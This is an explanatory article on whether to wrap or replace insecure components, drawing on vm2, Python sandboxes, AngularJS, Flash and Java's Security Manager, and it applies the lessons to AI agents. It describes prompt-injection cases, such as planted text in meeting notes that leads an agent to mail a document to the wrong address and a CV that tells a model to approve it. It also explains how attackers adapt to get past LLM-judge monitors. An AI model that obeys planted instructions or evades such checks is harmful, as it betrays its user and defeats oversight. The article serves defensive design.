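# When guardrails around an insecure component stop working: lessons from retired software for AI agents

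## What is the difference between wrapping an insecure component and replacing it?

Software often contains a useful component that is unsafe by design. Its developers can wrap that component in protection, or they can change the design so that the weakness no longer matters. They usually add protection first because it takes less work and breaks little for existing users. In several well-documented cases, including Adobe's Flash Player and Java's Security Manager, engineers spent years repairing the protection before they withdrew either the protection or the component it protected. Companies that build AI agents (language models that can read files, send mail or run programs for a user) now face the same choice, because an agent may follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the text it reads.

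### A program that runs strangers' code

A web browser is an everyday example. Almost every page comes with a script, a small program by the page's author. The browser runs it on the reader's own machine, where there may also be saved passwords and an open bank account. The part of the browser that runs scripts is called an interpreter, and it is both useful and insecure. We call such a part the *component*.

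Suppose the interpreter has flaws that let a specially written script read the user's files. The browser's makers could add a filter that inspects each script and refuses the ones that look dangerous. The filter is a *wrapper*, a layer that protects against a component's flaws without changing the component itself. A script that gets past the filter and reads the files is a *bypass*. The makers extend the filter each time they learn of a new bypass.

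They could also run the interpreter in a separate process, the operating system's unit for keeping running programs apart, and give that process no right to open files. A malicious script may still take over the interpreter, but it can't use it to open files, even if nobody recognised the script as malicious. This is a *replacement*, a design change after which stopping a whole class of attack no longer depends on catching each attempt. The term is slightly misleading because the makers may leave the interpreter's code unchanged and replace only what they rely on for safety.

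*Process isolation* runs untrusted code in its own process. An *in-process sandbox*, such as vm2, a package for running untrusted JavaScript, runs the code in the same process as the program it must protect and relies on the programming language to keep the two apart. Process isolation still requires trust in the operating system and processor, which can also have flaws. But it applies the same boundary to every script, so its developers don't have to predict what the next script will look like.

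Efforts to wrap insecure components have ended with developers removing the component, removing the wrapper, or moving the boundary to a stronger place. Adobe and the browser makers removed the component when they retired Flash Player, a plug-in for animation and video, and websites switched to other technologies. Java's maintainers kept Java but removed the wrapper, the Security Manager, which restricted what Java code could do. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that let a script infer the contents of memory in its own process. Browser makers then moved the boundary by beginning to put different websites in different processes.

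A withdrawn wrapper is the easiest of these outcomes to misread. Its makers may have concluded that it could never work, or only that too few people used it to justify maintaining it. These reasons have different implications for anyone deciding whether to keep patching.

### What a second layer is worth

The usual argument for wrappers is that nobody relies on just one. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, which means arranging several protections so that if one fails, another still works. Nuclear safety has the most developed version. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels, from conservative design that prevents abnormal operation to emergency response outside the plant, and calls the independence of the levels "a key element". It gives the example of a hazard such as fire, which can undermine that independence by both starting an accident and disabling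 the equipment for coping with it. Plants therefore keep redundant safety lines physically apart.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if they fail independently, because the second misses a tenth of what the first let through. If both miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%, and the second layer adds overhead without blocking any more attacks.

Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a schematic formula for two barriers:

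P ≈ q_c + (1 − q_c) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_c is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers at once, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate failure rates when that cause is absent. Suppose each layer still misses 10% overall, but half of those misses come from a shared cause. Then q_c is 5%, q₁ and q₂ are about 5.3%, and the pair misses about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% that independent layers would miss. Adding more layers with the same shared cause cannot bring the total below 5%.

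*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) set out to measure what layers are worth when checking the actions of AI agents. The test set held 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, close to the half-shared case above. The text patterns missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of the same judges, which is close to the rate expected from independent errors.

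Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud systems to the rule layer. The pack cut that layer's miss rate by at least a fifth but didn't improve a stack of three judges, because the judges together already stopped every case the new rules caught. So a team that tests each layer alone can see a layer improve while the whole system misses as many cases as before.

These results support "rules plus a judge" less strongly than they appear to. Yang detected no coupling between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent, and the rule layer missed 52.9% of actions from a field it did not target. Nobody in the study tried to get past the checks, either. I think this last gap matters most for any reader who takes the multiplication at face value, because a miss rate is measured over a collection of inputs, and an attacker does not choose from that collection at random.

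An attacker can keep looking for an action that the guardrails miss. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will get through 63% of the time. Someone who has seen the text patterns can also word a harmful action so that it avoids them all.

### The agent and the planted instruction

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agent as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into tool calls, such as opening a file or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model.

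A user might ask an assistant to send a colleague the document requested in the last meeting. The assistant fetches the meeting notes, and the model reads them in the same text as the user's request. The notes identify the document, but an outsider has also planted an instruction in them to send it to someone else. If the model follows that instruction, it calls the mail tool with the wrong address, and the document goes out from the user's own account like any other message.

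This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text containing instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) attributes it to current language models enforcing no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. His example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The meeting notes are a harder case because the user is relying on them to determine which document to send, so the assistant cannot simply ignore them.

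Researchers test agents with scenarios that have the same structure. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo, a widely used test set that pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed.

A *guardrail* is a wrapper around a model. For the meeting notes, it could be a classifier that scans them for planted instructions, a filter that checks the outgoing message, or added text warning the model to treat the notes as data. Training the model to resist injection changes the component itself but doesn't replace it, because safety still depends on the model resisting each attempt. *Adaptive attacks* are designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until they work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band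 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how such attacks have beaten most of the published guardrails and training-based defences that researchers tried them on.

### The reference monitor

An alternative to recognising attacks is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might write hostile programs. The report's central idea is the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

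- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any code that runs without the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson then checked a real system against the list: the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed GCOS III for tasks such as input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several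 times.

According to the report, if a system's designers ignored security, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". In Anderson's view, test teams that break in and report the holes do not change this, because fixing every flaw they find gives no assurance that they found them all.

Narisetty and colleagues apply the idea to agents by placing the monitor where a tool call takes effect. In the running example, a short conventional program would sit between the model and the mail tool. For this task, it would allow mail only to the named colleague. It would not search the notes for suspicious phrases, so it would not matter how persuasive the planted sentence was.

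This looks like one more wrapper, since the model inside is unchanged. It counts as a replacement because the system can now stop mail to the wrong person even if nobody notices the attack. That is true only while Anderson's requirements hold. If the agent can also run scripts that can send mail, the system does not always invoke the monitor. If the agent can edit the rules, the monitor is not tamper-proof. If the monitor is a second language model that judges each action, it is another guardrail, because nobody can verify it completely.

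### Least privilege and complete mediation

A monitor needs rules to enforce. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. Defence in depth is not one of them; *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a later addition. Two of the eight apply directly to agents.

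*Least privilege* means every program and user works with only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. *Complete mediation* means the system checks authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

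The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that neglects both. It gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's trusted identity, while the logs look legitimate. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a privileged program that an outsider manipulates in this way. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do.

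Least privilege is hard to apply to the assistant with the meeting notes because the planted instruction and the user's task both need the mail tool. Removing the tool would block both. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. Outsiders who can write in the notes have no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has read the notes would lose that right too, and the colleague would never get the document.

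Allowing the agent to email only this colleague, and only for this task, keeps the planted sentence from working while still letting the agent do its job. But an attacker could change the notes to name the wrong document, such as a payroll file, and the agent would send it to the permitted colleague.

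## Why could sandboxes inside a programming language never be finished?

Suppose an online shop lets its sellers write discount rules as short JavaScript programs. At each checkout, the shop's server runs the seller's rule, which has to read the order. The same server holds other sellers' data and the password to the shop's database. Starting a new process for every rule would slow the checkout, so the shop's developers may prefer an in-process sandbox meant to let the rule see only the order.

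Sandboxes of this kind include Python's rexec and later pysandbox, the expression sandbox in AngularJS (a framework for building web pages), and vm2 for JavaScript servers. Their developers gave up on all four, though vm2's founder later started again. Most of the trouble comes from the objects that the untrusted code shares with the *host*, the program that runs it.

### One object leads to another

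In JavaScript, the customer's order is an *object*, a bundle of data and functions. An object links to other objects, including the function that created it and a template it shares with similar objects, which link to others in turn. If the seller's rule gets access to one object that belongs to the host, it may be able to follow the links to something with the host's full powers, including the ability to start other programs.

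vm2 therefore tries to keep the rule from ever touching a host object directly. It uses *proxies*, a JavaScript feature that puts a stand-in in front of a real object. When the rule asks for the order's total, it asks the stand-in, and vm2's code decides what to hand back. If the answer is itself an object, the rule has to get a stand-in for that one too.

But objects also cross the boundary when nobody meant to pass them. If the rule causes an error in the host's code, the host creates an error object, and JavaScript delivers it to the rule. A result that isn't ready yet, such as the contents of a file, arrives through another kind of object, called a promise. vm2 has to catch all of these, because a single host object that gets through without a proxy can be enough for an escape. In the project's README, its introductory document, vm2's maintainers write that the number of routes between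 objects makes an airtight in-process sandbox "extremely difficult".

Sandboxes that don't use proxies can have the same problem. SCI, Borkent's interpreter for the language Clojure, confines a program to a list of permitted functions. *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* explains that a few functions on the default list can read any property of a JavaScript value. These functions look harmless, and Clojure programmers need them for ordinary work. But even a piece of text has properties that link to the rest of JavaScript, so a program can use these functions to follow the links out of the sandbox.

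### vm2 up to its discontinuation

Patrik Simek started vm2 around 2014 for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. In a farewell letter nine years later, Simek recalled that the aim was to run untrusted code without losing the speed of a single process. Node already had a module called vm for running code in a fresh environment, but it was a weak barrier, and vm2 added proxies around it. According to the old README, vm2 ran untrusted code "Securely!" and was "immune to all known methods of attacks", a claim that holds only until somebody finds a new method.

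An October 2022 alert from Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox* (2022), gave one escape a severity score of 10 out of 10. The next spring, version 3.9.15 fixed another escape, but researchers then found three more, which worked on 3.9.15, 3.9.16 and 3.9.17 in turn. Two further alerts, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library* (2023), give these three a score of 9.8.

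Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, counted eight security advisories for vm2 on GitHub in the year to July 2023, seven of them within four months. There had been none in the project's first eight years, but that doesn't mean the early versions were sound. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* includes an escape from versions before 3.6.11. When a user asked why so many flaws were appearing only now, the maintainer known as XmiliaH guessed that nobody on the project had looked into these cases before.

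The last of them came from SeungHyun Lee of the KAIST Hacking Lab, who reported it to the maintainers on 23 May 2023. Lee and the maintainers looked for a fix together but found none that satisfied them. In *Discontinued*, the thread where the maintainers announced vm2's end, XmiliaH wrote that fixing Lee's findings would mean changing the whole sandboxing strategy. The problem was that vm2 can only wrap values that pass through its own code, and Node sometimes intercepts a call from the sandbox first, so the call's arguments reach host code without a proxy around them.

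Simek's letter followed in July. In it, Simek blamed "the growing complexity of Node" and described the new escape as so complicated that a fix seemed impossible. Simek added that the problem went beyond this escape, because recent reports had shown that the project could not continue in its current form.

Some users in the thread were not ready to stop using vm2. One asked about refusing any program that contained certain words, and XmiliaH answered that there were many other ways to make the same calls. Another, who already ran vm2 inside a separate process, asked whether removing one variable would fix the vulnerability. A third had cut the sandbox down to two basic kinds of object and found that none of the published escapes worked any more. This may be a sensible precaution for a program that needs so little, but the user had tested only published escapes.

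vm2 also had too few maintainers. Vonblankenburg estimated that essentially two people maintained a package that more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used, and XmiliaH wrote of wanting to study all the details of Node but having limited time. But the maintainers said the problem would have come up eventually however much help they had, and Vonblankenburg came to think the approach itself had reached a dead end.

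### The revival and the flaws of 2026

In late October 2025, Simek resumed the project with a change titled "Resurrection" and released version 3.10. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* found no stated motive for the return. The next critical escape, with a score of 9.8, followed in January 2026. vm2 filtered what reached the rule through its own version of promises, but not what reached it through JavaScript's built-in version. A short repair added the missing filter.

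In May, The Hacker News reported twelve more critical flaws in vm2, while CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) counted thirteen. One of the twelve was a bypass of the patch for CVE-2023-37466. HackingPassion's *vm2 sandbox escape* traces that earlier flaw to Lee's work in 2023. XmiliaH, who had stopped maintaining vm2 because of flaws like these, reported five of the twelve.

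The project's *Changelog* lists 28 advisories closed in five releases, from 3.11.0 to 3.11.4. The first release closed thirteen and the last closed ten, including, as heise's *Node.js* reported, four with the maximum severity score. A high count alone proves little, because more flaws come to light when more people search for them, and some of these affected only unusual configurations. The three advisories in version 3.11.2 are more informative, since all of them concerned repairs from 3.11.0:

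- One repair had blocked a forbidden name in a program's text but not other ways of reaching the same thing.
- Another had changed how vm2 wrapped certain values, partly for the sake of symmetry, and the change opened a new escape.
- The third had added a helper to protect lists, and the helper's own internal list leaked host objects to the sandbox.

So repairs to other parts of vm2 introduced two of the three escapes. vm2's protective code runs in the same process as the untrusted code and uses the same kinds of objects, so each addition can create another way out. The maintainers knew this and wrote general rules for their own code, including one that the containers vm2 uses internally must never run code from the sandbox. Within weeks, they found a second part of vm2 that broke this rule.

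Advisories continued after the May releases. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026), from 17 August, describes another escape, with a score of 9.8, that an earlier fix had failed to prevent. On 27 September, OffSeq, a service that tracks security threats, listed a critical advisory about a mistake that any program checking file locations could make. When an application permitted a script to load one package, vm2 compared only the beginning of the package's location. The script could therefore also load a neighbouring package whose name began the same way, and that package's code would run in the host.

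### How the language adds paths

Error objects show how a repair can prove incomplete. In 2023, version 3.9.17 of vm2 closed a gap in the code that cleans host errors before they reach the sandbox. But a JavaScript error can contain other errors, and one of the May 2026 escapes relied on a type of error that does. The maintainers extended the cleaning to the errors inside that type and inside another type that holds a list of errors.

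According to another advisory in GitLab's collection, the code still ignored an error's *cause*, a field introduced in the 2022 edition of JavaScript, although the project's documentation had listed it as covered. The maintainers added handling for the field, but researchers bypassed the fix in two ways. One relied on the same error appearing twice during the cleaning, and the other on calling a host function indirectly.

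Each of these repairs handled the objects its author had in mind, and none was obviously careless. But the full set of objects depends on the JavaScript standard, Node, and V8 (the engine Node uses to run JavaScript), none of which vm2's maintainers control.

Upgrading Node could make an unchanged copy of vm2 vulnerable. Node 26, for example, enabled a feature by default whose promises came straight from the host, with no proxy in between. vm2's maintainers responded by removing the feature from the sandbox. GitLab's collection includes a later escape on Node 26 that breaks the same rule through a different function and works with vm2's default settings. Another escape depends on how V8 handles a change to its built-in promises.

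The advisory for one of the May escapes confirmed it on only one version of Node. Wenxin Jiang, a research engineer at the security company Socket, told CSO Online that few installations were therefore at risk, but that the boundary failed completely on those.

Anderson's reference monitor has to check every access and be small enough to analyse completely. vm2's proxies can check every access only if the maintainers know every route between two objects, and finding every route means understanding most of Node and V8. Nobody has proved that finding them all is impossible. A language designed for confinement from the start might do better. One user in the discontinuation thread moved to Endo, a project that restricts JavaScript itself so that programs can share objects more safely. But "never finished" is a fair description of vm2, because its boundary changes whenever Node changes.

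### Python's two attempts

Python's developers had faced the same problem earlier. Their standard library once included rexec, a module for running code with restricted powers. Python 2.2 then introduced a new kind of class, the construct from which programmers create objects, and it gave restricted code new ways to escape. The developers disabled rexec in Python 2.3, in 2003. They explained in the release notes that nobody had the interest or time to fix it, and told anyone who depended on it to use something else.

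Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, later spent three years on another attempt, pysandbox. Other developers warned that the design was unsafe. In November 2013, Stinner wrote on Python's development mailing list that they had been right and that pysandbox was "broken by design". Python lets a program inspect its own objects in detail, which gave untrusted code too many ways to escape. A single bug anywhere in the interpreter could also defeat the sandbox. By Stinner's count, the core of Python 3.4 had more than 126,000 lines of C code, all of which had to be secure. Anderson had raised the same objection to GCOS III forty years earlier.

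Stinner also found that, to block the known escapes, pysandbox had to forbid so much that ordinary Python stopped working. A program could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, Python's basic lookup table. The host could not pass in its own objects either, because pysandbox had no general way to put a proxy around them. Stinner judged the result unusable for anything much more complicated than arithmetic. He could not solve this by relaxing the rules, because each one was there to block an escape.

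vm2's maintainers could have made the sandbox safer by letting the seller's rule do less, and in places they did, as when they deleted the feature that arrived with Node 26. But a sandbox that loses enough abilities is no longer a way to run JavaScript and becomes a small calculator. That would be enough for some shops, but they would do better to write the calculator directly, because they would then add abilities one at a time instead of hunting for the ones they had forgotten to remove.

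Stinner advised running the whole Python interpreter inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox within Python. The operating system then limits what the interpreter can do, and the untrusted code can use every feature of the language.

### A sandbox that was never meant for security

AngularJS had problems for a different reason. A page built with it contains *expressions*, short pieces of code that AngularJS evaluates to fill in, for example, a customer's name or the total price. A sandbox kept these expressions away from the browser's more powerful objects. The AngularJS team had intended the sandbox to discourage developers from putting too much of a program's logic into the page, and it did that reasonably well.

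But the AngularJS sandbox sounded and looked like a security feature. Some websites copied visitors' text into their pages before AngularJS processed them, which let visitors write AngularJS expressions. The sites' developers could hope that the sandbox would make this harmless. The AngularJS team kept repairing the sandbox as security researchers found new ways past it.

The AngularJS team removed the sandbox in version 1.6, released in December 2016. Removing it also made the framework smaller and faster. The AngularJS security guide explains that developers kept relying on the sandbox for protection, even though anyone who controlled a page's expressions had always been able to run arbitrary JavaScript. The guide tells developers to keep visitors' text out of expressions.

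Removing the sandbox made a website with this mistake easier to attack as soon as its owners upgraded, because attackers no longer needed a bypass. The team's decision makes sense only if the sandbox led more developers to make the mistake than it protected from the consequences, or if the effort spent repairing it would do more good elsewhere. The team had seen how developers used the sandbox and believed the first condition held, but nobody seems to have measured it.

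Removing the sandbox was also less disruptive for AngularJS than it would have been for vm2. An AngularJS website rarely needs to evaluate strangers' expressions, so its developers could stop without losing anything. The shop with the discount rules can't stop running sellers' code without giving up the service.

### What is left in their favour

vm2's maintainers now open their README with a warning. They expect that people will find new bypasses, tell users to install updates promptly, and say that vm2 should not be anyone's only line of defence. For code from completely untrusted sources, they "strongly recommend" stronger isolation. The same warning was on vm2's project page in March 2026, before the flaws of May.

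They also list alternatives, with a rough judgement of each:

| Alternative | How it separates the code | Speed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| isolated-vm | A separate V8 instance with its own memory for objects | Fast | In maintenance mode; users must update V8 by hand |
| Separate process or worker thread | Limited permissions for the process or thread | Medium | The host must convert data to pass it across |
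| Container or virtual machine | The operating system or virtual hardware | Slow | Takes time to start and uses more resources |
| Managed cloud service | Another company's servers | Variable | Network delay and dependence on the provider |

isolated-vm is the alternative that Simek recommended in 2023. Its instances, which V8's developers call isolates, do not share objects, so the problem that wore down vm2's maintainers mostly disappears. The README groups it with tools that give "true process or hardware-level isolation", which is too generous, because the isolates still run in the host's process. A flaw in V8 could let code cross from one to another, and a Spectre attack might read the host's memory.

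The isolated-vm project doesn't have a large team either. It is in maintenance mode, which usually means that its developers fix problems but add little. Vonblankenburg reported that it was already in maintenance mode in July 2023, when thousands of projects were being told to move to it.

The README also gives the case for staying with vm2. It suits programs that need close integration with the host's objects and fast, direct calls, especially when the code comes from a fairly trusted source, such as a company's own staff or vetted plug-in authors. If the shop wrote all its discount rules itself, a sandbox could still stop a badly written rule from changing an order by accident, since the rule's writer wouldn't be trying to bypass the sandbox. Adam Reynolds, a researcher at the security company Sonatype, suggested to CSO Online that users treat vm2 as a convenience and not as "a hard security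 boundary".

This is a reasonable position, but vm2 is both convenient and hard to secure because the rule can work with the host's objects almost directly, which also makes it fast. With a separate process, the shop has to turn each order into plain data, send it over and read back the answer. That takes extra work and time, but the rule never holds anything with a link to the host.

The trust argument also needs checking from time to time, because a vetted author can lose control of an account, and a tool that began with internal users may later open to customers. The shop would then be among those the maintainers advise not to rely on the sandbox, even though neither the code nor the sandbox had changed.

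### Why people kept using vm2

After July 2023, anyone who installed vm2 from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, could read a notice that it had critical security issues and was unfit for production. The notice was still on npm's *vm2* page in June 2025. Yet vm2 was downloaded about 1.48 million times a week, averaged over twelve months, according to a June 2026 copy of Snyk's page on the package.

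That average shows that vm2 still had users after two years of official discontinuation, but it doesn't measure how many people were knowingly running strangers' code in an abandoned sandbox. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and many projects include vm2 only because another package does. Reynolds noted that an application that never gives vm2 an attacker's code may not be at risk. Most of the twelve months also fall after the revival, when vm2 was getting updates again.

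HackingPassion, a personal blog and a weaker source, reports that vm2 downloads barely changed after the 2023 notice and attributes this to the lack of a clean replacement. The discontinuation thread makes that explanation plausible. One person asked for a version of isolated-vm that would accept the same commands as vm2, to make switching easy, and another replied that full compatibility would be hard to achieve. Code written for vm2 assumes it can use host objects directly, which isolated-vm doesn't allow, so a team that switches has to redesign how its program and the untrusted code communicate.

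Some users maintained the old sandbox themselves. The workflow-automation company n8n published its own copy of vm2, which had reached version 3.9.25 by June 2025. The last official release before the revival was 3.9.19. n8n's copy still included Simek's letter telling readers not to use the library in production.

For more than two years after the discontinuation, then, people kept using the package without official repairs. Anyone who stayed on it was running a sandbox with published escapes and no prospect of a fix, which was worse than when the maintainers were still struggling to patch it. The revival gave these users patches again, but it also gave them a reason to put off the redesign.

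## What ended Flash Player, the Java Security Manager and Chrome's script filter?

Many vm2 users kept using it because they had no easy way to switch. Adobe could retire Flash Player, which had far more users, because by 2017 browsers could do most of what it did. Flash's security flaws gave browser makers a strong reason to want it gone, but it had stayed in use for years despite them. Java's maintainers withdrew the Security Manager mainly because hardly anyone used it. Chrome's developers dropped the XSS Auditor, a filter for malicious scripts, after attackers had learned to bypass it and to use it to attack the sites it protected.

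### Old code open to every page

Flash Player was a plug-in, an extra program that browsers loaded for content they couldn't show themselves, such as Flash games and videos. The browser fetched each Flash file and passed it to the plug-in. The file could contain scripts as well as pictures, sound and video, so Flash Player needed interpreters for the scripts and decoders for the rest. Any website could supply a file, and the same plug-in worked across browsers, so an attacker could use one flaw against a large share of people online.

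Flash Player was native code, which runs directly on the processor, and its programmers had to manage memory themselves. If such code writes past the end of a list, or keeps using memory after releasing it, an attacker may be able to take over the program with a specially made file. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes, but Adobe would have had to rewrite the plug-in to use one.

The public CVE list of known vulnerabilities has 1,172 entries for Flash Player from 2001 to 2019. A rough sorting by the words in each entry gives this breakdown:

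| Type of flaw | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 802 | 68% |
| Bypassing a sandbox | 91 | 8% |
| Reading or checking input wrongly | 61 | 5% |
| Web-specific flaws, such as script injection | 58 | 5% |
| Other ways to run an attacker's code | 42 | 4% |
| Tricking users into clicking something | 13 | 1% |
| Other | 105 | 9% |

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported about a third of Flash's vulnerabilities. In *The Year In Flash*, she traced many of them to the older of Flash's two scripting languages. That language let a script redefine almost any function, including ones that Flash's native code would call partway through a task. The script could then delete the object the native code was still using. Researchers reported more than a hundred flaws of one such type in a year.

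Adobe couldn't forbid everything odd that a file might do, because some old files relied on such behavior. An attack in October 2015 used a class in which a variable had the same name as an inherited function. Flash's developers had written in the source code that they ought to reject such duplicates, but that doing so caused problems with existing content.

### Layer after layer

Browser makers first tried to contain the plug-in. In December 2010, *Rolling out a sandbox for Adobe Flash Player* (Schuh and Pizano, 2010) announced that test versions of Chrome would run Flash in a sandbox. Unlike vm2, this sandbox relied on the operating system to keep the plug-in away from sensitive resources. It was close to what this report calls a replacement, but the first version protected only some resources. Three months later, Chrome 10 turned it on by default for Windows Vista and newer. *A Mini-Newsletter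 From Your Google Chrome Security Team* (Chromium Blog, 2011) called the sandbox "useful defense in depth".

A team from the security company VUPEN then used a Flash flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. According to SecurityWeek, Google followed with a stricter sandbox meant to stop such an attack from taking over the whole computer. Some early users of that version complained of choppy sound in videos. The protection also depended on the browser. In Internet Explorer, attackers used Flash's data structures to exploit flaws in the browser, so Flash was useful to them even when the flaw was not in its own code.

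The next defences made Flash's memory harder to abuse. In July 2015, a break-in at Hacking Team, an Italian maker of surveillance software, exposed attacks on *zero-days*, flaws in Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed. CIO's *Latest Flash Player version has improved exploit defenses* explained that at least two of these attacks shared a step with many other Flash attacks since 2013. Flash stored the length of each vector, a list of numbers, next to the list itself. An attacker who could overwrite the length with a larger number could make Flash treat the neighbouring memory as part of the list.

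Project Zero and Adobe answered with three changes that month, which Brand and Evans describe:

- Flash moved vectors to a separate area of memory, away from the objects that attackers usually corrupted.
- It placed its main memory area at less predictable addresses.
- It stored a secret check value with each vector's length and shut down if the two did not match.

These changes took away a convenient way of exploiting a flaw but didn't remove the flaw. Brand and Evans expected attackers to adapt and called the contest a "cat-and-mouse-game".

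Attackers switched to byte arrays, another kind of list. *The art of reverse-engineering Flash exploits* (Oh, 2016) identifies the October 2015 attack as an example, so the switch took about three months. In December, Adobe added check values to byte arrays and extended its memory separation to more objects. Less than a month after Adobe announced this work, Tripwire's *Blast a hole in Adobe Flash and earn $100,000* reported that someone other than Adobe was offering that sum for a way to exploit Flash.

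Flash had gained another layer of protection, Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, shortly before the July changes. It checks certain jumps within a program against a list of valid destinations and shuts the program down if a jump goes anywhere else. Attackers had often relied on redirecting such jumps. But the first version for Flash did not cover the machine code that Flash generated while running a script. Adobe closed that gap in June 2015, and researchers then showed a way around the new protection too.

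Some repairs led to new vulnerabilities. Virus Bulletin's *Ubiquitous Flash, ubiquitous exploits and ubiquitous mitigation* (2015) summarises work by Chun Feng and Elia Florio, who found that one Flash vulnerability had resulted from an imperfect fix for an earlier one. Silvanovich's list for March 2016 includes an exploitable flaw in a check that was supposed to stop Flash from using memory it had already released. vm2's maintainers later had the same problem.

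Still, the layers of defence helped. Silvanovich had been finding about one flaw a day, but by mid-2016 she found about one a week. One attack from late 2015 had to trigger its flaw around 600 times to get past the newest defences, and a zero-day of April 2016 didn't work on an up-to-date Flash Player. But as some types of flaw became rare, others took their place. MDSec's *Adobe Flash Exploitation Then and Now* (2018) reported that even in 2018 an attack got past some of the hardening.

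Browser makers also reduced the number of pages that could reach the plug-in. Under *click-to-play*, Flash content ran only after the user agreed. Google's 2016 proposal for Chrome exempted the ten most popular Flash sites for a year to avoid prompting users too often, according to Fortune (2016). Chrome also began to block invisible Flash content, which made up 90% of all Flash on the web, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google Chrome To 'De-Emphasize' Flash Starting Next Month*). A malicious advertisement could then no longer start unnoticed, but an attacker could still get the user to click by promising a video.

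### Why Flash ended when it did

On 25 July 2017, Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020. In *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*, Adobe wrote that open standards such as HTML5, the newer version of the language used to write web pages, had become a viable alternative and that most browser makers were dropping plug-ins. Adobe did not give security as a reason.

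A company has little reason to mention its product's flaws when retiring it, so the omission proves little. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft and Google had already decided to phase Flash out because of its many security holes. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, published the same day, said the open technologies were faster and more power-efficient, then added that they were also more secure.

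Mobile phones had weakened Flash years earlier. CMS-Connected's *Google Chrome Set to End Support for Adobe Flash* lists the objections that Apple and other critics had raised: poor security and performance, heavy battery use and no support for touch. It also says Apple wanted developers to write iPhone apps instead. Adobe later gave up on Flash for Android as well. Website owners who wanted visitors on phones therefore needed a version without Flash, and once they had one, they could show it to everybody.

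The share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% by July 2017. Wccftech's *End of Flash Is Close* put the figure at 8% in 2018 and partly credited click-to-play. Browser makers had introduced click-to-play partly for security, and it pushed websites to switch away from Flash, so security and falling use are hard to separate as causes of Flash's end.

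The number of flaws can't by itself explain why Flash was dropped. The same CVE list has 1,999 entries for Internet Explorer, 2,033 for Chrome and 2,442 for Firefox, all well above Flash's total. These counts depend on how much code each program has and how openly its makers report flaws, so they don't show that Flash was safer. Browser makers kept repairing their browsers, which people could not do without, but they could drop Flash once HTML5 could do most of what it did. Security gave them a reason to hurry, but without a substitute they would probably have had to keep adding layers of protection around Flash.

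Adobe gave more than three years' notice to move off Flash and promised regular security patches during that time. Games, lessons and video services relied on Flash, and ending it suddenly would have broken them.

### Java's permission checks

The Security Manager had been part of Java since the first version. Browsers then ran *applets*, small Java programs that came with web pages, and the Security Manager blocked their access to the user's files and network. Programs already on the machine ran without restrictions. Mullan (2021) recalls in *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire the Security Manager, that Java had only eight packages of built-in code at the time, few enough for the relevant ones to call the Security Manager before every sensitive operation.

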